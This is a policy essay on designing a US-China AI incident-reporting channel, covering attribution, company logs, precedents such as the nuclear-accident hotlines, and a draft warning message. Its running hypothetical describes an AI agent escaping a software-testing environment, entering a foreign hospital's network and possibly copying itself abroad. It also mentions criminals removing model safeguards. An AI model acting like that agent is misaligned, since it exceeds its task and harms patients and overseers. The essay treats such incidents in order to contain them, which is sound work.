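The doubt about logs is realistic after the Hugging Face break-in. The task record is probably the most useful evidence. If a company could show that it had asked its agent to solve a harmless test problem, and had stored the record where nobody could alter it afterwards, B would have some reason to believe the attack was an accident. A state could still fake such an accident, but it would have to prepare the false record before the attack.

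A case from December 2026 shows how thin the evidence can be. American officials thought hackers linked to China were "most likely" responsible for breaches of US government systems, including FBI and CIA networks, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, which relays a New York Times report. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for cyberdefence and others had adapted for attacks. LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, says specialists based the link to China on the hackers' active hours and the kinds of networks they chose.

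Both clues could become less reliable as AI carries out more of the hacking. An automated tool can run at any hour, and one that attacks hundreds of targets at once reveals less about its user's aims. Artex's Chinese origin proves little about who used it, because other people could obtain it. But Microsoft separately reported that groups linked to China had used it. The Chinese embassy replied that China opposes hacking and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear it, according to RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA*.

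The embassy's reply suggests why false claims of accident may be less dangerous than they appear. A government that calls its attack an accident has to admit that the agent came from its country, and it invites questions about the company, the task and the logs. Most attackers would do better to deny everything or keep quiet. The false claim becomes attractive mainly once the victim has traced the agent.

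Governments may also avoid detail because any complete list of cross-border AI intrusions would include spying that both the US and China do and intend to continue. Donald Trump acknowledged this spying when he said of the breaches, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The two governments could exclude espionage, but then each would have to decide whether an AI agent in one of its hospitals was spying before it knew whether the agreement applied.

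### Companies hold the facts

A government that describes a case in detail is also making a promise on behalf of companies whose internal activity it may not be able to see. The reporting delays of 2026 showed how long a developer can take to discover what its own agents have done. Once it knows, it has reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits, investigations and the loss of trade secrets. Diplomats who promised a full report within a day might therefore lack the information to write one.

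Before the September talks, the American government floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Engineers would probably understand each other's logs faster than diplomats could. But the laboratories are competitors, and a company can't assure Beijing that its government did not order an attack. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate after the year's break-ins.

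Governments that know little about these cases have a reason to describe them sooner. A company that knows which facts its government will need can preserve them, as airlines preserve flight recorders. If no case has been described, its lawyers have to guess which of millions of logged actions somebody may later want.

Open-weight models are a harder case because there may be no company to ask. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, call securing these models an unsolved technical problem. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and run it on rented American computers to attack the hospital without the developer's knowledge. The Chinese government could then truthfully say that it has nothing to report, and the US government could say that the model is Chinese.

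Neither government has much commercial reason to describe this case in detail. Chinese companies use open models to spread their technology at home and abroad, and the Trump administration encourages American open models too. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict open models as an indirect way to hold back its AI industry. The governments could avoid this problem by asking who can stop the agent rather than who made the model. In this example, the American company renting out the computers can stop it, so the United States would have something to report even though the model came from China.

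### Chips and copied models

The AI talks take place alongside a dispute over who may have the technology. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight Kimi K3 model in July 2026, White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice in September. A Chinese embassy spokesman said accusations that China had stolen AI technology were unfounded and politically motivated, according to *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

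Disputes over chips cause as much trouble. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on the technology behind AI, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027. The report adds that Scott Bessent's Treasury helped draft the new restrictions, so Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States while his department works on limiting China's chips.

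This makes some cases almost impossible to describe neutrally. If officials discuss a "stolen model", the Americans may bring up distillation. If they discuss cutting off a rogue agent's computing power, the Chinese may take this as a proposal for more control over chips. Trump also mixed the subjects. At the briefing where he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

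One government might also suspend the talks to punish the other over something else. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

The usual answer is to limit the talks to safety. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude chip controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should cover only safety, and he does not think tighter controls would rule out cooperation. But this suits Washington better than Beijing, because it removes China's main complaint from the agenda while the restrictions continue. The Chinese delegates at Geneva turned to export controls as soon as they could.

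Even so, the new restrictions did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting, where, according to the Chinese account, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI. But that promise was general and did not require them to agree on anything involving chips.

### The case for staying vague

Some diplomats would regard vagueness as an advantage, because a precise trigger shows an attacker how far it can go. If governments have to contact each other only when a hospital is out of action for an hour, an attacker can stop after fifty minutes. The United States has long declined to say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, partly so that China cannot plan around the answer.

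Describing the cases precisely also limits leaders' choices. Once an incident has publicly met an agreed trigger, a president must either look weak by doing nothing or risk escalating the crisis by responding. Trump could dismiss the December breaches because no rule required him to treat them as more than spying. Vague wording also lets two governments with different aims sign the same text, which may be the only reason the September agreement exists.

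MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until regular exchanges between technical experts have restored a minimum of trust. On this view, demanding definitions at the start could end the talks before the officials know each other.

These arguments justify vagueness about responses better than vagueness about warnings. Uncertainty about how a country will retaliate may deter an attacker, but unclear rules about when to call another government mostly deter the official who would have to make the call. For example, a duty officer in A might learn at night that a company's AI agent may be inside a foreign hospital's computer systems. If nobody has listed such a case, calling might reveal a secret, wrongly accuse a company or annoy a minister. Not calling is safer for the officer, so a channel without defined cases is likely to go unused. Governments could define what they will report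 without disclosing how they might respond.

The risk that a threshold will encourage conduct just below it is also smaller for accidents, because nobody plans an accident to fit a threshold. A government might still claim that an incident was slightly too small to report, but if there were no threshold, it could stay silent about even a large incident without giving a reason.

The two governments could have agreed on a confidential list of cases while staying vague in public. Bessent's remarks of 10 November do not settle whether they did. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. A confidential list would meet most of the diplomats' objections if the duty officer had a copy.

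### The same restraint for different reasons

McGuire has a more basic doubt about the talks. He thinks competition between the United States and China complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither a government that expects to win nor one that expects to catch up has much reason to accept limits now. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but Chan told AFP that a "grand bargain" is very unlikely, according to The Straits Times.

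MacCarthy and Schonander offer a way for two countries to cooperate without a bargain. Each country adopts a restraint because it believes doing so is in its own interest, and the two then announce it together. Their example is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's, and they negotiated only the timing and form of the announcement. Sheehan calls such discussions and actions "parallel".

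This would avoid several of the obstacles. If neither country is giving anything up, each has less reason to suspect a trap and no concession to trade for chips. For example, each government could tell its AI companies to keep unalterable records of what their agents do, just to protect its own hospitals. Beijing may also want to protect the Communist Party's rule. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten that rule by causing nationwide chaos, and that the Party probably fears an American laboratory's model more than a Chinese one.

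A duty to warn is harder to justify in this way, because the warning mostly helps the other country. If A tells B about the agent in the hospital, B can protect its patients, but the warning embarrasses one of A's companies and A may face a demand for compensation. A has a strong reason to warn only if it fears that B will mistake the agent for an attack and retaliate. That fear would be real if the agent were in a missile force's network, but fairly weak if it were in a single hospital. Each government's self-interest could therefore lead it to warn others about the most dangerous incidents, but governments would probably have to bargain over warnings about the rest.

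## What would a working protocol contain, and would it be used?

If country A decides to warn country B about the agent in its hospital, somebody in A has to know whom to call and what to say, and somebody in B has to answer. The published terms of the September 2026 agreement promise a US-China channel but name no office to run it. Paul Triolo expects each country would need technical staff for the job, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

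### From the first alert to the last call

A complete procedure has eight steps, and the table lists who could take each one. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but the other government bodies are only candidates, suggested on the basis of the work they already do. "None named" means that the published terms of the September agreement assign nobody to that step.

| Step | Washington | Beijing |
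|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, or the victim | The developer, or the victim |
| Report to government | California's emergency office under SB 53; no federal office named | None named; perhaps the Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Assessment | None named; perhaps the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models | None named; perhaps CNCERT, the national computer emergency team |
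| Warning | Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue; no duty office named | He Lifeng leads the dialogue; no duty office named |
| The other side's questions | None named | None named |
| Containment | The developer and the cloud company, with the FBI if they need compelling | The developer and the cloud company, with the Ministry of Public Security |
| Help | None named; perhaps CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | None named; perhaps CNCERT |
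| Closure | None named | None named |

A developer may take weeks to notice, so the victim's government should also be able to start the procedure by sending the hospital's records of the intrusion.

The company's report to its own government then has to reach someone abroad who can use it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, defines incident reporting as a formal, generally one-way notification to a designated authority. For a protocol between governments, the authority also needs legal permission to pass the company's information to a foreign government, and a way to relay questions back to the company, because most of the foreign government's questions will be for the company's engineers.

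It also matters whether the authority can punish the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses how reporting systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. American pilots, for example, send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. A developer might tell such an agency about an escaped agent sooner than it would tell a prosecutor. In China, rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, some of them within an hour. These rules are better suited to a hospital reporting an intruder in its network than to a developer reporting an incident caused by its own agent.

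Officials assessing the report must establish whether the agent has crossed a border and whether anyone can stop it. If the governments are rivals, officials must also ask their own armed forces and intelligence services whether the apparent accident is one of their operations. A duty officer needs the authority to ask this at any hour and get an answer.

Once B has the warning, it will have questions, and the people on the line must be able to answer them. The Geneva talks of 2024 are a bad precedent because, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. A similar mismatch during an incident would leave engineers in B asking a diplomat in A about log files the diplomat might not understand. A would also want to know what B will do with the answers. Triolo told VOA that whether a channel lasts would depend on how it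 protects sensitive information. The two governments might therefore agree in advance not to use what they learn for spying or in trade disputes, though neither could check that the other kept the promise.

Companies do most of the containment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response, and government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum adds that preparation, such as written response plans and tested escalation procedures, helps a great deal. When the victim is in another country, the developer's engineers should also coordinate with the victim's, because an abrupt shutdown can do further harm. If the agent has encrypted patient records, for example, shutting it down abruptly could destroy the key needed to recover them.

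Rival governments will probably help each other by sharing information. B's hospital would be very unlikely to let engineers from A into its network, but it could use a list of the agent's methods and the flaws it exploited. For misuse, Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* proposes that the two governments share examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected objectives and the type of attacker. Police would also need the attackers' names.

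The protocol also needs a way to close an incident, because otherwise neither government knows when it can stop worrying. A and B could agree on a short written account of what happened, record what they still dispute, and keep the logs for a fixed period. Godek and Elmgren include consultation and review after an incident among the four functions of their proposed standing dialogue. According to Defense-Aerospace (2020), officials from the two militaries agreed in 2020 on the need for regular channels to "conduct post-crisis assessment".

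### A draft warning for the hospital

The draft below covers the version of the case in which the agent got out of its test environment on its own. All times are GMT.

> First message from the duty officer of A to the duty officer of B, sent Wednesday 00:15. **Facts known:** An AI agent run by a company in A entered the network of the Central Hospital in B at about 19:10 on Tuesday. The company recognised the agent as its own at 23:30. It had given the agent a software-testing task that did not mention the hospital. We attach the network addresses that the agent used. **Facts unknown:** We do not know whether the agent opened, copied or changed patient records, whether it left any program behind, or whether it entered other networks in your country. We do not know why it chose the hospital. **Intent:** No part of our government ordered or approved this entry. We asked our armed forces and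 intelligence services before sending this message. The company says that none of its staff or customers ordered it either. We are checking that. **Action under way:** The company shut the agent down at 23:40 and is preserving its logs. It is searching for copies and has suspended its other agents of the same type. You can block the attached addresses without harming any service we know of. Please keep the hospital's records of the intrusion. **Next contact:** We will call at 02:15, whether or not we have news. Until then, an engineer who can answer technical questions is available on the attached number.

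The message doesn't use the term "loss of control", since A and B may define it differently. It also separates what A's government has checked from what the company has told it. If the check with the intelligence services would take until morning, the officer should send the warning anyway and write "we are checking" rather than issue a denial, because a false denial would discredit every later message on the line.

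The promise to call at a fixed time matters because, if A goes quiet without one, B can't tell whether A's officials are busy or hiding something.

Other versions of the case would need different wording. If a customer had ordered the agent to lock the records, A would name the customer to B's police and say what its own police were doing. If the agent had copied itself to rented computers in five countries, A would have to ask for help and admit that the company could not stop the agent. That message would be the hardest to send and the most harmful to delay.

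### What the precedents required

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages travelled dangerously slowly. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its messages to a telegraph runner, and that the ambassador could only pray he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The 1963 hotline agreement set up a direct link between the two governments that carried typed text rather than speech. It required each government to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not specify which events called for a message or require anyone to reply.

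The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents specified which events required notification. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Both governments pledged to maintain their safeguards against accidental use and to use the hotline "in situations requiring prompt clarification", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

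"Unexplained" is the agreement's most useful word for AI, because it meant a country had to report an incident even if it didn't yet know the cause. The duty to make the weapon safe is harder to apply to AI. A general can order soldiers to disarm a bomb, but an official may have to persuade a company to switch off its agent, or find that copies of the agent are running elsewhere.

Ruhl proposes an AI version of this agreement. It would cover incidents, and could also require each country to notify the other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches. The two governments might accept the rules on incidents but not the notification requirement, since announcing a training run would reveal to a rival how fast a country's AI development is moving.

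The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with smaller and more frequent events, such as warships and aircraft manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. It called for three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or planes, according to FAS. Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and officers met every year to review how the agreement was working. A 1973 protocol added a pledge not to stage simulated attacks on non-military ships. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. The United States had proposed the talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS.

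The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in January 1998. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 calls it the two militaries' first confidence-building mechanism. It requires them to consult through an annual meeting and working groups, where officers review how ships and aircraft have behaved, but these consultations don't oblige anyone to pick up a telephone during an encounter.

Washington and Beijing have two publicly known lines for that purpose: a hotline between the capitals, set up in 1998, and a defence telephone link from 2008.

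### Would anyone pick up?

The record of these arrangements is mixed. According to Ruhl, American and Soviet leaders used the hotline to try to reduce tensions during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He cautions that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can observe how events would have gone without the hotline.

His best US-China example is from 2020, when American defence officials learned that the Chinese military was worried about a surprise attack that October. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, reportedly told his counterpart over the defence link that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. The call seems to have reassured Beijing. But when it became public the next year, Donald Trump suggested that Milley had committed treason. That may well make an American officer hesitate to tell China about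 an AI accident.

Ruhl says the Chinese party-state has a history of ignoring crisis lines. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to answer the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

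In August 2022, China went further and cut off contacts because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended "the hotline", but China's announcement listed talks between commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime consultations, without mentioning a telephone line. The two countries did not agree to restore contact until November 2023, and actual use remained limited.

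The U.S. Department of War has said it wants military communication to "endure, regardless of broader strategic dynamics". Beijing has treated such communication as something to withdraw when relations deteriorate, which is somewhat understandable if the United States values it more than China does.

Governments, however, have withheld information about accidents inside their own countries. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of the 28th, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Early cases of SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. International rules at the time required governments to report only three diseases, and SARS, being new, was not one of them.

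New rules followed both disasters and helped, but they did not end the delays. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which it had learned of from public sources the day before. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, although a first answer was due within 24 hours under the revised rules.

An AI incident channel is more vulnerable to this second kind of failure. In the balloon case, Washington wanted to talk and Beijing didn't. In the hospital case, B would be eager for a call, but A's officials might never make it. Sweden's detectors exposed the Soviet silence within three days because the fallout could be traced to its source, whereas the hospital's logs might never be enough to trace the incident to A's company.

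Routine use of the line would reduce both problems somewhat, although a minister could still order the technical staff to stop using it. If they spoke every week, a call at midnight would be less unusual, and an unanswered one would be harder to pass off as an oversight.

### The military talks of November 2026

The armed forces would handle some AI incidents, and they were working on their own channel that autumn. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication and prevention. According to a Pentagon statement relayed by UA.News, they discussed additional crisis channels and ways to exchange information quickly. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, represented the United States, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented China. The Pentagon disclosed no specific agreement.

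Reports disagree about whether this was the group's first meeting. UA.News and Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* say it was, and the latter says the group grew out of the September understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping. China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Global Times (2026).

The later meeting was more likely the fourth than the first. A crisis communications working group had already met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, in what Defense-Aerospace described as its first session. Both reports that say "first" also call the later meeting the first such meeting since the September announcement, and somebody may have shortened that phrase. If China counts the 2020 session as the first, the group met four times in about six years, which is infrequent for people who are supposed to recognise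 each other's voices in an emergency.

Diário de Notícias notes that China announced a crisis-communication memorandum in September without describing the new mechanism, and American statements after the summit did not mention the mechanism. The newspaper lists a confrontation over Taiwan as one likely focus. None of the accounts of the November meeting mentions AI.

Other contacts continued through a tense month. The US and Chinese militaries held their maritime consultations in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times. The United States tightened its chip restrictions that week, but China kept the meeting, whereas it had cancelled others in 2022. The two militaries had also met in Hawaii in May. These meetings are only modest evidence that such contacts would continue if the leaders stopped meeting, because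 both took place during a year of friendly summits.

If an American military drone's software failed near a Chinese ship, the defence link would be the natural channel to use. A protocol needs a rule for cases that could go through either this link or Bessent's channel. The rule could be that whoever hears of a case first informs the officials on the other channel and stays responsible until those officials accept it.

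### What the current proposals would add

The most ambitious proposal came from the Center for American Progress before the September talks. It wanted five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would lead both countries to slow development in the future;
- a working group to discuss slowing down, with a date for its next meeting;
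- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control.

The think tank did not expect the two governments to agree on a slowdown at once. Under its proposal, they would explore one in the working group with scientists, companies and safety organisations. On 8 September, Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The September agreement created the channel on paper and set a date for further talks, but its published terms do not define a threat or set up a working group on slowing down.

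The Center for American Progress says that none of this requires mutual trust, only that each government understands how dangerous losing control would be. That is plausible for the red phone, which the think tank defends despite the mixed history of such lines. It is less convincing for a slowdown, since a government that slows down has to believe its rival is doing the same. The think tank also wants the United States to publish some safety practices even if China does not reciprocate, because that would make Chinese models safer. Publishing them requires no trust, but it assumes that control techniques give a competitor little advantage, which Guest and Williams doubted.

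Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, expects less. She describes the dialogue and channel as voluntary confidence-building measures, with no means of enforcement or verification. She assumes that the two governments remain rivals and share only a wish to avoid an unintended crisis. But a voluntary measure works only while both governments choose to use it, as events in 2022 showed.

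In *Before the first AI crisis*, the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis arrives. This approach appears to assume that the two governments can start talking without trust, and that contact may produce it. Godek and Elmgren propose a structure for such talks, in which a coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, military and civilian. The subgroups would agree on definitions, share information routinely and set up notification procedures. Godek and Elmgren base this on experience with the maritime consultations and similar dialogues, which they think can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both countries see some practical or strategic value in attending.

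Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the US and Chinese governments should start by discussing how they test models for extreme risks. They could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before its release. They should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. Although Singer doesn't trust China with these details, he trusts it to recognise the danger, and points to the Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder called the results of those tests similar to Anthropic's. Singer also rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises.

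Singer's agenda contains no procedure for incidents, but it would help with the assessment step. Officials who had compared test methods would better understand a report about a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Main element | Assumption about trust | Step it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | Red phone, and talks on slowing development | Self-interest is enough | Warning |
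| Kelly, Mishra and Murphy | Routine contact | Contact may build it | Questions |
| Godek and Elmgren | Standing dialogue with technical subgroups | Practical value keeps both countries attending | Warning and closure |
| Lonergan | Voluntary confidence-building | Rivals need only a shared fear of accidents | Warning |
| Singer | Shared methods for testing extreme risks | Both accept the danger; neither shares sensitive details | Assessment |

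Sceptics would accept part of this. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market American think tank R Street, supports channels for managing crises but warns against letting talks drift toward enforceable limits on AI companies. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* doubted that the governments would use an alert system effectively, citing mistrust, competition and the absence of private companies. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". But the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little when they agreed on a link in 1963 and on which accidents to report in 1971.

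None of these proposals puts much emphasis on the companies' role in detection and containment, although the procedure begins with the companies. I would put a domestic duty for companies to report incidents, and a technical desk staffed at night, ahead of nearly everything else on the lists. Either government could set these up without the other's consent.

### Two countries or many?

A channel between two governments is fast and discreet, because one duty officer calls another and few people need to know. It can also handle an incident that starts elsewhere. Ruhl imagines China learning that an AI system in a third country is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and they may have only minutes to act. In his example, nobody calls the third country, whose officials might be the only people able to switch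 the system off.

A bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out countries such as Australia. A multilateral duty to warn affected states would have covered Australia, but at best it would have saved only the time between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare intrusion in August and its message to Canberra in September.

The United States could have warned Australia the same day without any new agreement, because the two are close allies with established intelligence and cybersecurity contacts. A government with no such ties to the United States or China would depend much more on a multilateral rule. If an AI agent from a Chinese company got into a Peruvian hospital's computer systems, neither the September channel nor an alliance would oblige anyone to tell the Peruvian government.

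| | US-China channel | Multilateral channel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One call, if someone answers | Fast if states warn victims directly; slower if a central body must approve the message |
| Secrecy | Few people need to know | More governments see the report, so senders will leave more out |
| Warning third countries | No duty in the published terms | Can be a duty to every affected member |
| The Australian case | Does not apply | Applies once Washington knows |
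| If relations break down | Either country can cut it off | Others can still send and receive warnings |

Under the nuclear convention of 1986, a country that has an accident can warn affected states directly or through the IAEA, and may give the agency information in confidence. An AI body could work similarly, receiving reports and passing them on without inspecting laboratories or deciding who was to blame. It would need staff available at all hours who could understand technical reports, and a list of whom to call in each country.

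Proposals for a body of this kind exist, but governments have not adopted them. In December 2023 a United Nations advisory group on AI said that international governance should include monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses. In its final report the next year, the group did not recommend creating an agency. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for describing AI incidents, which would make reports easier to compare but doesn't oblige governments to submit them.

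MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the bilateral dialogue could grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries. They cite the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an instructive model but regret that its initial members did not include China. They insist that any global forum stay "rigidly non-regulatory". A mailbox for warnings might meet that condition if its members were free to choose how to respond. A body with more power could stall if a member insisted on consensus, as Russia has at the Security Council.

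Washington and Beijing could cover much of the gap without waiting for a new organisation. They could add a sentence to their own protocol saying that when either government learns of an incident affecting a third country, it will warn that country as quickly as it would warn the other government. The sentence would also have to say which of them sends the warning, or each might assume that the other had done so.
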